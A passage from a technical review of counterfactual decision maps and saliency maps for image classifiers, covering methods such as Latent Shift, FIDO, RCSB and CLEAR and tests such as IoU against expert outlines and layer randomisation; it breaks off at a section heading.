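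A test on faces is harder to interpret. Feghahati and colleagues trained a network to separate blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men with 95% accuracy. CDeepEx marked the eyes more than the hair and suggested that lighter eyes would move a dark-haired woman towards "blonde". xGEMs marked most of the face and suggested darker eyes. To check which was right, the researchers edited the eyes by hand. Lightening them raised the score for "blonde", but the plotted score stayed at or below about 0.08, while the score for "dark-haired" stayed above 0.9. The edit confirms the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that the network relied mainly on eye colour.

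### A map of what may vary

ABELE, by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, reverses the usual meaning of a marked pixel. It compares the image with other images that get the same answer. The program works as follows:

1. Encode the image and generate many codes near its code.
2. Discard any code that a second network, trained to detect fakes, judges implausible. Decode the others and let the classifier label them.
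3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts these labels from the codes.
4. Generate new codes that satisfy the tree's rule for the original class, and decode them. The resulting images are called exemplars.
5. For each pixel, subtract each exemplar from the original image and take the median difference.

ABELE needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works with classifiers that have no gradient. In its maps, yellow marks pixels where the median difference between the image and the exemplars is close to zero, and red and blue mark pixels where the exemplars are typically brighter or darker than the image. Guidotti and colleagues interpret yellow areas as those that must stay as they are, and red and blue areas as those that can change without affecting the classifier's answer. In their examples, a 9 could have a tighter loop and a boot could have a higher neck.

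The exemplars support the claim about red and blue better than the claim about yellow. If five exemplars differ from the image at some pixel by −50, −50, 0, 50 and 50, the median is 0 and the pixel is yellow, even though it varied widely without changing the classifier's answer. ABELE also subtracts the exemplars from the original image rather than from its reconstruction. On handwritten digits, its autoencoder's typical error was about 44 on a scale from 0 to 255, so some of the red and blue may come from poor reconstruction.

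### Showing only the largest differences

Nearly every pixel changes a little when the code moves. To make a map readable, researchers usually hide all but the largest differences, and the cutoff can be very high. In *Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions*, Fontanella, Li and colleagues (2024) applied Latent Shift to CT scans, which are X-ray images of the brain taken in slices. For each of the 5,772 scans in their data, experts had recorded whether it showed a lesion (tissue damaged by lack of blood) and which part of the brain was affected, but they hadn't outlined the lesions.

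For a scan with a lesion, the program moved the code until the lesion's score fell below 0.01. It then subtracted the new image from the original scan and displayed the 1% of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) with the largest differences. A processed scan has 2.2 million voxels (500 × 400 × 11), so a cutoff applied to the whole scan would leave 22,000.

The marked voxels usually clustered around the lesion when it was easy to see. They were more scattered when it was faint, but usually still included the right region. Fontanella and colleagues took the scatter as a sign that the classifier was less certain of the location. The scatter could also come from the cutoff, which marks the same number of voxels in every scan. If no region changes strongly, it marks voxels with small differences elsewhere to reach that number. Some of these differences may be reconstruction errors, because the program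 subtracted the generated image from the original scan.

A related paper, *ACAT* (Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), used scans from the same stroke trial and made maps to guide a second classifier towards the relevant part of the brain. At that stage it isn't known whether a scan contains a lesion, so the program makes one counterfactual image with a lesion and one without. It takes the absolute difference between each image and the original, rescales both differences to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. The rescaling gives the two differences equal weight even if one counterfactual barely altered the scan.

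ACAT's maps were tested on scans with known lesions, using only the lesion-free counterfactual. The brightest pixel was in the correct brain region, out of six, in 65% of cases, compared with 58% for Latent Shift and 61% for a plain gradient map. This test measures the position of a single pixel, so it reveals little about the rest of the map. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Generation and Anomaly Detection in Brain Images* (2023) describes ACAT as able to find where a scan should change but not exactly how. Its method therefore uses ACAT's map as a rough guide and has a diffusion model redraw the marked regions. The difference between the original and redrawn scans gives the final map.

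### Putting the difference back

One can test a map by adding part of it to the original image and running the classifier again. Matsui, Taki and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, did this with a network that identifies which of seven tasks a person was performing from a picture of brain activity. They trained a generator to redraw any activity picture in one pass, without a latent search, so that the classifier would assign it to a chosen task. Subtracting the original from the redrawn picture gives a signed map, positive where more activity would have favoured the chosen task and negative where less would have.

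Matsui and colleagues set the lowest-ranked pixels of each map to zero, added the rest of the map to the original picture and counted how often the classifier chose the target task. They did this for 478 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, using another task chosen at random as the target, and for 40 that it had mislabelled, using the true task as the target.

| Share of the map removed | Flips among 478 correct pictures | Flips among 40 mislabelled pictures |
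|---|---|---|
| 0% | 476 | 40 |
| 20% | 470 | 40 |
| 40% | 327 | 39 |
| 60% | 125 | 38 |
| 80% | 9 | 24 |

As a control, they added the difference between the two tasks' average pictures, adjusting its strength for each case. This flipped only 4 of the 478 and 2 of the 40, so the generator's changes were far more effective than the average difference between tasks.

The bottom row shows that for correctly labelled pictures, the top fifth of the map was almost never enough to change the answer. A display limited to the top 1% or 5% could therefore leave out most of what moved the score. The mislabelled pictures probably needed less of the map because they already lay close to the boundary between tasks. It is unclear whether Matsui and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed value. If they did, they removed the strongest decreases first, which would make the maps look weaker than they were.

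Faint differences can also have a large effect on the classifier's choice. In another experiment, researchers applied the generator eight times in a row towards the same task and subtracted the third picture from the eighth, which left a fine texture. When they added this texture to other brain pictures, it was hard to see, but the classifier chose the matching task 55% of the time on average, compared with about 14% expected by chance.

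### What subtraction loses

Even without a cutoff, a difference map doesn't show what kind of change took place. Take a row of eight pixels in which a bright object, four pixels wide, lies on a dark background:

20, 20, 80, 80, 80, 80, 20, 20

The table gives the result of subtracting this row from several altered versions.

| Change | Altered row | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Object grows by one pixel on each side | 20, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 20 | 0, +60, 0, 0, 0, 0, +60, 0 |
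| Object moves one pixel to the right | 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80, 80, 20 | 0, 0, −60, 0, 0, 0, +60, 0 |
| Object brightens | 20, 20, 90, 90, 90, 90, 20, 20 | 0, 0, +10, +10, +10, +10, 0, 0 |
| Object darkens | 20, 20, 70, 70, 70, 70, 20, 20 | 0, 0, −10, −10, −10, −10, 0, 0 |
| Whole image brightens | 30, 30, 90, 90, 90, 90, 30, 30 | +10 at every pixel |

When the object grows, the map marks only its edges. When the whole image brightens, the map marks everything. Latent Shift takes absolute values, so brightening and darkening the object give the same map. Growth and movement each leave two marks of 60, and a reader would struggle to tell them apart without the signs. In the CDeepEx test on faces, absolute values would have hidden the disagreement about whether the eyes should become lighter or darker.

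A cutoff makes this worse. If the object grows and brightens by 10, the pixel differences are 0, 70, 10, 10, 10, 10, 70, 0. A map of the top quarter of pixels shows the two edges but not the brightening. The edges have the largest differences because the object contrasts with the background, regardless of how much weight the classifier gives them.

One of the radiologists who examined Latent Shift's maps for Cohen and colleagues noticed that the classifier often seemed to use the boundaries of an abnormality rather than the abnormality itself, and wondered whether this was a different style of interpretation. The example suggests a simpler explanation, at least for changes of size. A classifier that measures the width of the whole heart would produce a map of the heart's borders, because those are the only pixels that change when the heart shrinks. The radiologist also saw marks everywhere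 except the abnormality, for instance in the opposite lung. A change in size can't explain those marks, but a general change in brightness could.

*Align-Deform-Subtract* (Eastwood, Li and Williams, 2022) separates these kinds of change. It shifts, rotates and scales one picture of an object to match another, bends it to fit, and then subtracts. The size of each correction measures one kind of difference. The paper tests this on 1,000 pairs of computer-generated teapots whose true differences were known. Mean squared error, the usual summary of pixel differences, had a correlation of 0.01 with the true horizontal shift, while the method's measure reached 0.91. For changes in width and height, the method's correlations were 0.71 and 0.90, compared with 0.14 for mean squared error. The bending step failed, with a correlation of 0.01, so the method could detect that a teapot had grown but not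 that its shape had changed. The paper does not apply the method to decision maps.

Cohen and colleagues used optical flow, which estimates how far and in which direction each small patch moves from one image to the next. If the heart shrinks, it could show the borders moving inwards, whereas a difference map shows only two bright bands. Optical flow is less suited to a lesion that fades without moving.

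A difference map also doesn't show how much each pixel's change contributed to the score. In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the search brightened every pixel by 0.2, so the map was flat. Multiplying each change by the classifier's weight for that pixel gives 0.8, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to the total rise of 0.8. The negative value means that brightening the second pixel lowered the score. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) does something similar for real networks, using path attribution. This method gradually turns a baseline image into the original, adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies them by each pixel's total change. The baseline is often a black image, but the paper uses a healthy-looking counterfactual of the patient's scan, so the map highlights a pixel only if it changed and the classifier responded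 to it.

The simplest remedy is to show the images themselves. Cohen and colleagues join the series into a short looping video, hence the name "Gifsplanation", and they say that a still map contains only a small part of the information. In a video, viewers can see whether a feature is growing or darkening. The software proposed for Captum can also print the classifier's score in the corner of each frame. However, a reviewer of that proposal pointed out that the library's convention is to return a single map. The developer changed the code to do this by default and return the details needed for a video only if the user asks for them.

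## Can the search be confined to one region of the image?

A latent search can change any part of an image, so its decision map may mark changes that weren't needed to flip the classifier's label. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method redrew until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, but it also changed the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Nobody could tell from this image alone which change had flipped the label.

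Confining the edit to one region removes part of this uncertainty. Some programs search for the smallest region that determines the score. In others, the user or a second program chooses the region.

### Searching for the region

Fong and Vedaldi had already searched for a region by optimising a mask, but they filled the region with blur. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) kept the search and replaced the blur with the output of an inpainter, a generative model that fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings. The method, FIDO, estimates what the classifier would output if it had no information about the region.

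Let x_r stand for the pixels in the hidden region and x_rest for all the others. The classifier's probability for class c, without the region, is an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

p(c | x_rest) = average of p(c | x_rest, x_r), over fillings x_r drawn from p(x_r | x_rest)

The inpainter supplies the fillings. A mask z holds a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to replace, so the image that the classifier receives is

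φ(x, z) = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x̂

where x̂ is the inpainter's picture and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score s is the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p). Chang and colleagues tried two objectives:

- **Deletion:** minimise s(φ(x, z)) + λ × (number of pixels replaced)
- **Preservation:** minimise −s(φ(x, z)) + λ × (number of pixels kept)

Deletion looks for a small region whose replacement destroys the score. Preservation looks for a small region that can hold the score up by itself while the inpainter invents the rest of the picture. (The printed formulas have the two penalties the wrong way round for a mask in which 1 means "keep".)

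Even a coarse grid of 56 by 56 cells allows 2³¹³⁶ masks, too many to try, so FIDO gives each cell a probability of staying. It draws a batch of random masks, fills the holes, and uses the gradient to make the better masks more likely. After 300 batches, which take about a minute on one GPU, the probabilities form the map.

Deletion produced more stray marks, especially when the filling was a plain average colour. Chang and colleagues suspect that deletion is too easy to satisfy because raising the score of any of the 999 other classes lowers the original class's score, much as in an adversarial example. They used preservation for the remaining experiments, so their main results concern the smallest region that keeps the classifier's answer, which may differ from the region whose loss would change it.

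They compared six fillings on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using two measures for which lower is better. The first is the saliency metric. To compute it, they cropped each photograph to the smallest box that holds all the marked pixels, enlarged the crop and classified it again. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the class's probability, so a small box that the classifier still recognises scores low. The second is how often the box fails to match one that a person drew around the object.

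| Filling | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| GAN inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The GAN inpainter has the best result on the first measure and the worst on the second. Chang and colleagues expected something like this, because their maps mark a few informative pixels while people draw boxes around whole objects. Some of those pixels lie outside the object, such as part of the net around the fish in a photograph of a tench. This is a reasonable defence, but the saliency metric rewards compactness in itself. The human boxes scored 0.392 on it, far worse than FIDO.

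The inpainter alone did not produce the improvement. When Chang and colleagues combined it with Fong and Vedaldi's mask, the best of eight settings scored 0.535 on 1,000 images, against −0.092 for FIDO (lower is better). That mask can partly blur a pixel, but the inpainter needs to know which pixels are missing. The program therefore has to apply a cutoff, and the results varied widely with its value.

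### Changing only the filling

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured the effect of the filling more directly. They ran Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square, LIME, and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask, each with and without the inpainter that Chang and colleagues had used. The simplified mask starts empty and adds the two pixels with the largest gradients at each step until the probability of the class falls to chance.

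One photograph of a freight car shows the problem with covering parts of an image in grey. A grey square over part of the car lowered the classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391, while greying out patches of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. LIME relies on many such greyed images, and the classifier gave about a fifth of them one of only three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. When the inpainter filled the regions instead, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

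Greying or blurring a region also leaves evidence of what was there. Agarwal and Nguyen cut 1,000 birds out of photographs and filled the holes in different ways. A second classifier still named the right species in 26.4% of cases after blurring, 13.3% after greying and 8.9% after inpainting. Random noise lowered the figure further, to 4.4%, though it doesn't resemble anything in a real photograph.

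The inpainter improved all three methods on ImageNet. The deletion score in the table is the average probability that remains as pixels are greyed out in order of their rank in the map, so a low score means that the top-ranked pixels mattered.

| Method | Localisation error, before and after | Deletion score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9%, 38.95% | 0.200, 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05%, 26.55% | 0.136, 0.117 |
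| Simplified mask | 24.4%, 24.03% | 0.153, 0.131 |

Inpainting improves localisation only modestly. For the mask, simplifying the search had already cut the error from 29.35% to 24.4%, and inpainting reduced it by less than half a percentage point more. Computing the deletion score also involves greying out pixels, which Agarwal and Nguyen criticise. They name the simplified mask with inpainting as the best method on this score, but LIME with inpainting has the lowest (best) score on both of their datasets.

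The maps also became steadier. LIME's map varies with the random seed, and it varied less with the inpainter. For the sliding square with a larger patch, the average change in probability fell from 0.09 to 0.04 when the patch lay wholly outside the object.

A realistic filling can also mislead. When the square covered part of the freight car, the inpainter painted the missing part back in, and the probability fell less than it had with grey. This correctly answers Chang and colleagues' question, since the rest of the car makes the hidden part predictable. But because the inpainter restored the evidence, the small drop doesn't show that the classifier ignores that part, though a reader could take it that way.

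Agarwal and Nguyen also disagree with Chang and colleagues about the objective. Under preservation, the inpainter has to fill in a whole background around a bird, which it never learned to do, and it paints feathers and beaks into the scenery. Those additions can support the score even though the kept pixels don't contain them. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore used deletion, and their simplified mask had a lower localisation error than FIDO (24.03% against 27.9%). The two methods differ in more than the objective, so this comparison doesn't show which objective is better. The error also varies with the test setup. FIDO's error was 57.0% when Chang and colleagues used a fixed cutoff, but 27.9% when Agarwal and Nguyen tuned the cutoff on separate images and tested only photographs that the classifier got right.

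### Healthy tissue as the filling

For a medical scan, a doctor usually wants to know what the classifier would predict if the same tissue were healthy. *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images* (Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines deleting a diseased area as replacing it with its healthy-looking equivalent.

Uzunova and colleagues generate the replacement with a variational autoencoder trained only on healthy images. Given a scan with a lesion, it should return a similar scan without one, because it has not learned to draw lesions. They then search for the parts of the original that must be replaced with the healthy version to change the classifier's output. They tested the method on cross-sectional retinal scans from patients with age-related macular degeneration and on brain scans with lesions. It gave better results than the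 four established methods they compared it with.

The autoencoder may partly determine where the marks fall. *Generative Deep Learning Models for the Automatic Analysis and Synthesis* (Uzunova, 2021) uses autoencoders to roughly detect diseased areas without annotated training data. Where the scan already looks healthy, the replacement is nearly identical to the original, so substituting it can hardly change the score. If a classifier relied partly on the shape of the skull, which also varies among healthy people, the autoencoder would reproduce the skull and the map would leave it blank.

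### Removing information and putting something in

A mask shows where a program removed information, but not what the program put there instead. With FIDO, the replacement also varies, because the inpainter draws a new one for each random mask. A latent change, by contrast, alters the image in a specific way, such as making the heart narrower or the fur longer.

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use a cat to illustrate the difference between heat maps and counterfactual images in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. The heat maps of the regions that support "Egyptian cat" and "Persian cat" both cover the face, so neither shows how the classifier separates the two breeds. The counterfactual image gives the cat longer, fluffier fur.

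Inpainting and latent search also test different things. An inpainter fills the hole with whatever usually belongs there, regardless of the classifier, so a large fall in the score means that the original contents were unusually good evidence. A latent search chooses the filling for its effect on the score, so it may succeed even in a patch of grass that had not affected the score, by painting in something that does. Sobieski and colleagues show such an edit, which changed the classifier's answer from "guacamole" to "cabbage" by filling the guacamole bowl in the photograph's background with cabbage. The edit shows that cabbage in that position would change the answer, but not how much the classifier had relied on the guacamole. Measuring that would require replacing the guacamole with something neutral.

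### Confining a diffusion search

Sobieski and colleagues' method, RCSB, treats the explanation as a conditional inpainting task. Given an image x*, a region R and a target class y, it searches for a realistic image x that the classifier assigns to y and that matches x* at every pixel outside R. The region can come from the user, from a program that outlines named objects, or from a saliency map.

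RCSB works on the pixels instead of a short latent code, using a diffusion-type model that learned to fill noisy holes in images. The program mixes noise into the region and then removes it over 100 steps. At each step, it estimates the finished image, calculates how that estimate should change to raise the target class's score, smooths this gradient over successive steps, and shifts the noisy region accordingly. The pixels outside the region don't change, so the classifier has a clean context from the start.

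To get a region automatically, the program uses Integrated Gradients, a saliency method based on path attribution. The highest saliency values are scattered over many pixels, so the program sums them within small square cells and keeps the cells with the largest totals.

Sobieski and colleagues also ran the same search inside a random irregular region of each photograph, chosen without regard to the image's content. The table gives flip rates for ResNet-50 on three pairs of ImageNet classes, with around 2,000 photographs per pair in the automatic setting.

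| Source of the region | Share of the image | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Random shape | 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape | 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Outline of the animal | up to 40% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

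Sobieski and colleagues present the random shapes as a hard test that their method passes. But if the search can flip the classifier's answer by changing almost any fifth of the picture, a flip in one region doesn't show that the region matters more than others. Their hand-drawn regions support the same conclusion, since the answer changed from cat to "tiger" when the search changed only the paws, and also when it changed only the snout.

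They argue that a confined edit supports causal conclusions about the classifier. This is right for the pair of images in question, because they are identical outside the region, so whatever changed inside it must have caused the new answer. But the edit doesn't show what caused the original answer, which may have depended on other parts of the picture. It also doesn't show which of several changes inside the region caused the new answer, and a region as large as a whole zebra may contain many.

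### Confining a search through the latent code

Luu and colleagues search the latent space of Stable Diffusion and use Score-CAM to choose the region. Like related methods, Score-CAM produces a heat map by combining the activity patterns in a late layer of the classifier. It weights each pattern by its measured effect on the class's score. The program makes a mask of the area where the heat map for the current label exceeds 0.5, shrinks the mask to the size of the latent code, and sets the gradient to zero outside it.

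Setting the gradient to zero outside the region slows the search but doesn't reverse it. Let u be the full gradient and v the part that remains. Each entry of v either equals that of u or is zero, so u · v = ‖v‖², and the cosine of the angle between them is ‖v‖/‖u‖. If the region holds a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. The angle stays below 90 degrees as long as the region holds any of the gradient, so a small enough step still moves the classifier's output towards the target. The search may still fail to reach the target, however. When Luu and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7, which shrinks the region, the flip rate on 100 images fell from 100% to 95%.

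A mask on the code doesn't fully protect the pixels, because the decoder redraws the whole image. Luu and colleagues adjust the decoder and the background part of the code separately for each photograph, over 500 steps. The background's mean squared error still rises from 0.0050 to 0.0081 during the search. Each explanation takes about 150 seconds.

A newer method deals with the background more simply. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use a flow model that works on the code of an encoder and decoder. The program mixes the image's code with noise, 60% to 40%, and carries it back to a clean code in 20 steps. In each step it does the following:

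1. Take the flow model's velocity v and use it to estimate the finished image.
2. Paste the editable region of that estimate into the original photograph, and give the result to the classifier.
3. Calculate the direction u in which the code should move to raise the target class's score.
4. Choose a new editable region by running Grad-CAM, a relative of Score-CAM that uses gradients, on the pasted image for the target class.
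5. Move the code along v, adding u only inside the new region.

After the last step, the program restores the original pixels outside the final region, so the background matches exactly. Without this restoration, the mean squared error there was 0.011.

The directions u and v can conflict, since the flow model steers towards a natural image and the classifier steers towards the target class. *CLEAR* splits u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it. If the part along v points opposite to v, *CLEAR* weakens it in proportion to the conflict, removing 40% of it when the cosine of the angle between u and v is −0.2 and all of it at −0.5 or below. In practice, 83% to 89% of the opposing part remained.

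Zeng and colleagues tested each choice by adding or removing a smile in photographs of faces. The full method flipped 99.6% of the classifier's answers while selecting 5% of the image, plus a small margin. Removing the opposing part reduced this to 95.6%, and keeping the first region throughout reduced it to 93.7%. With a region of 3%, the flip rate was 88.0%. *CLEAR* was also 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest earlier pixel-based method in the comparison.

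The realism scores in this comparison come mainly from the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Sobieski and colleagues point out that leaving original pixels in place lowers FID artificially. In *CLEAR*'s smile test, the program copies more than nine-tenths of a typical image from the original, which would help its score even if the mouth looked wrong. A variant of FID that compares separate groups of images reduces this effect, and *CLEAR* also did best on that variant for faces.

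An edit can be confined to one region without a generative model. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generative method explains one black box with another. To find out what would make a classifier change a scan's label from healthy to diseased, their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased. It takes the pixel values from the part of that scan that is enough by itself to produce the diseased label. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those values, enlarging the rectangle if the label doesn't change. A clinician can choose where the rectangle goes. The resulting patch may not look like disease, but Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to show what the classifier will label as disease. To find the part that is enough for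 the label, the program covers the rest of the diseased scan with a constant value, typically zero. This brings in a problem known from older methods, which is that the blank areas can themselves affect the classifier's output.

### When a saliency map chose the region

In *CLEAR*, the decision map is blank outside the area that Grad-CAM picked, because the program restores the original pixels there. The map can therefore show changes only inside that area, even if Grad-CAM picked the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the pixels outside a region exactly does not establish that the region separates relevant from irrelevant content. The same applies to RCSB when Integrated Gradients supplies the region.

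Luu and colleagues come close to treating such agreement as confirmation. To check that the classifier relies on the details they had added, they ran Score-CAM on the finished images for the new label, and it highlighted the changed features. But they had also used Score-CAM to select where those features could appear. The check could have failed, because it uses a different image and label, but it can't reveal an error that Score-CAM makes both times, such as a general tendency to highlight the middle of an object.

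Independent support would have to come from regions that were not selected with the saliency map. One can run the same search in other regions of the same size and see whether it fails more often or needs a larger change. Sobieski and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison for zebras and sorrel horses. They used each of 11 saliency methods to select a fifth of the image, and the flip rates ranged from 86.0% to 98.4%. The plain gradient gave the highest rate, perhaps because the search itself follows gradients and works well where they are large. The flip rate was 87.1% with regions from Grad-CAM and reached 87.6% with random shapes of the same size or smaller.

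## How do decision maps compare with saliency maps?

Nobody has a correct map of a neural network's reasons to check other maps against, so researchers rely on indirect tests. A map can do well on one test and badly on another. The most common test compares each map with a region a medical expert marked.

### Overlap with an expert's outline

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two areas match. It is the number of pixels inside both areas divided by the number inside at least one, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A map has shades instead of a border, so it needs a cutoff first. Cohen and colleagues kept as many of the brightest pixels as the expert's outline contained. This favours the map, because in real use nobody knows the size of the abnormality in advance. It also makes the score easy to interpret. If a share s of the marked pixels falls inside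 the outline, then

IoU = s / (2 − s)

A score of 0.33 therefore means that about half of the marked pixels are inside the outline, and a score of 0.03 means that about 6% are.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues compared Latent Shift with three gradient methods on three chest X-ray classifiers, using 80 images for each finding. The gradient methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network. The table gives the average IoU for one of the classifiers, along with that classifier's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

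| Finding | AUC | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Airless lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
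| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

No method is clearly best. Of the 14 combinations of classifier and finding across all three classifiers, Latent Shift has the highest score in six, the plain gradient in five and guided backpropagation in two, with one tie. The scores also vary widely between images. For airless lung tissue, Latent Shift's scores average 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

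Two maps could each have half their pixels inside the box around a heart without sharing any pixels. Similar scores therefore don't establish Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that Latent Shift produces maps similar to those from the other methods.

Scores for different findings aren't directly comparable either, because large regions are easier to overlap by chance. Pixels marked at random would score about 0.11 if the outline covered a fifth of the image, but only 0.01 if it covered a fiftieth.

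### Why overlap does not measure faithfulness

For collapsed lung, the classifier's AUC was 0.78, yet almost none of the marked pixels lay inside the outline, whichever method made the map. One of the radiologists who examined the maps suspected that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung because it detected a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a tube is good evidence that a patient has or recently had a collapsed lung. If so, a map that correctly showed what the classifier used in those cases should mark the tube and get a low IoU, while a map that marked the collapsed area would get a high IoU despite showing the wrong basis for the prediction.

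Cohen and colleagues could not tell whether the fault lay in the maps, the outlines or the classifier. They suggest that images of 224 by 224 pixels may be too coarse to show the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung, in which case the classifier would have to rely on other signs.

A high score is just as ambiguous. The heart is in roughly the same place in most chest X-rays, so a program that always marked that place would overlap most of the experts' boxes without running the classifier.

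Overlap (IoU) has another problem as a measure of decision maps. A map of a shrinking heart marks only the heart's borders, so it can't fill a box drawn around the whole heart. Cohen and colleagues also report that longer latent codes gave higher IoU, but that the resulting changes to the image were spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease. They came to doubt that IoU captures the quality of an explanation. However, a plot in their appendix, based on ten images, shows no strong trend in IoU as the code gets longer.

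*Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) applies Latent Shift to CT scans and shows a slice with a clear build-up of fluid. Latent Shift and the plain gradient both marked the fluid, but guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM did not. The paper counts this as a failure of the last two methods only if the classifier uses the fluid, an assumption that earlier work left unstated. Otherwise, it treats the results as conflicting.

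Different classifiers may also need different reference outlines. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several kinds of network to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They retrained each kind ten times and made saliency maps for every version. Maps were usually stable across versions of the same kind, but maps from different kinds generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings equally well. If the maps are at least roughly faithful, equally accurate networks rely on different parts of the same picture, so no single outline can be right for all of them.

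*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) similarly distinguishes interventions, which measure how sensitive a program is to something, from overlap, which measures agreement with a reference.

### Resetting the classifier layer by layer

A faithful map must at least depend on the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector doesn't use a classifier, so the resemblance made it unclear whether the maps depended on one.

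Their cascading randomisation test answers it as follows:

1. Make a map of an image with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Reset the next layer down as well, and repeat until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how closely the new map resembles the first.

Resetting a classifier's layers to random values erases what it has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random.

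Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Cohen and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer test on 40 chest X-rays. They ranked the pixels in each new map by importance and calculated the correlation with the original ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Latent Shift's correlation fell fastest. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even when much of the network was random. The results were very similar for the other findings.

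Cohen and colleagues removed the signs from all the maps before comparing them, because Latent Shift's maps have none. This may have worked against Integrated Gradients. Adebayo and colleagues had found that with signs, the correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers, but without signs, the map kept much of its original order.

Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a map as an account of what a classifier has learned. Passing shows at most that the map depends on the classifier's weights, and the method whose maps change fastest isn't necessarily the most faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that maps of unrelated random noise get close to the best possible result under a common measure of similarity. The same is true of rank correlation. A program that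 drew new random noise each time would produce maps with a correlation of about zero, so it would pass without any information about the classifier. Plain gradients resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when a network's upper layers are reset. If the lower layers pass on no information about the surface of a lake, the lake should stay unmarked after the reset. It stayed unmarked in their experiment with a photograph of a fish. Many networks also have shortcuts that carry signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues reset one late layer in such a network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. The chest X-ray classifiers have similar shortcuts.

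Other tests rank the methods differently. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with blurred copies and checked whether the score fell most in the areas a map had marked as most important. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well in a modified randomisation test on specially designed tasks.

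For decision maps, the test resets the classifier but not the decoder. Even a search guided by a completely random classifier can therefore change the image only in ways that the decoder has learned. The resulting map may differ from the original and still look anatomically sensible.

### Covering the pixels that a map marks

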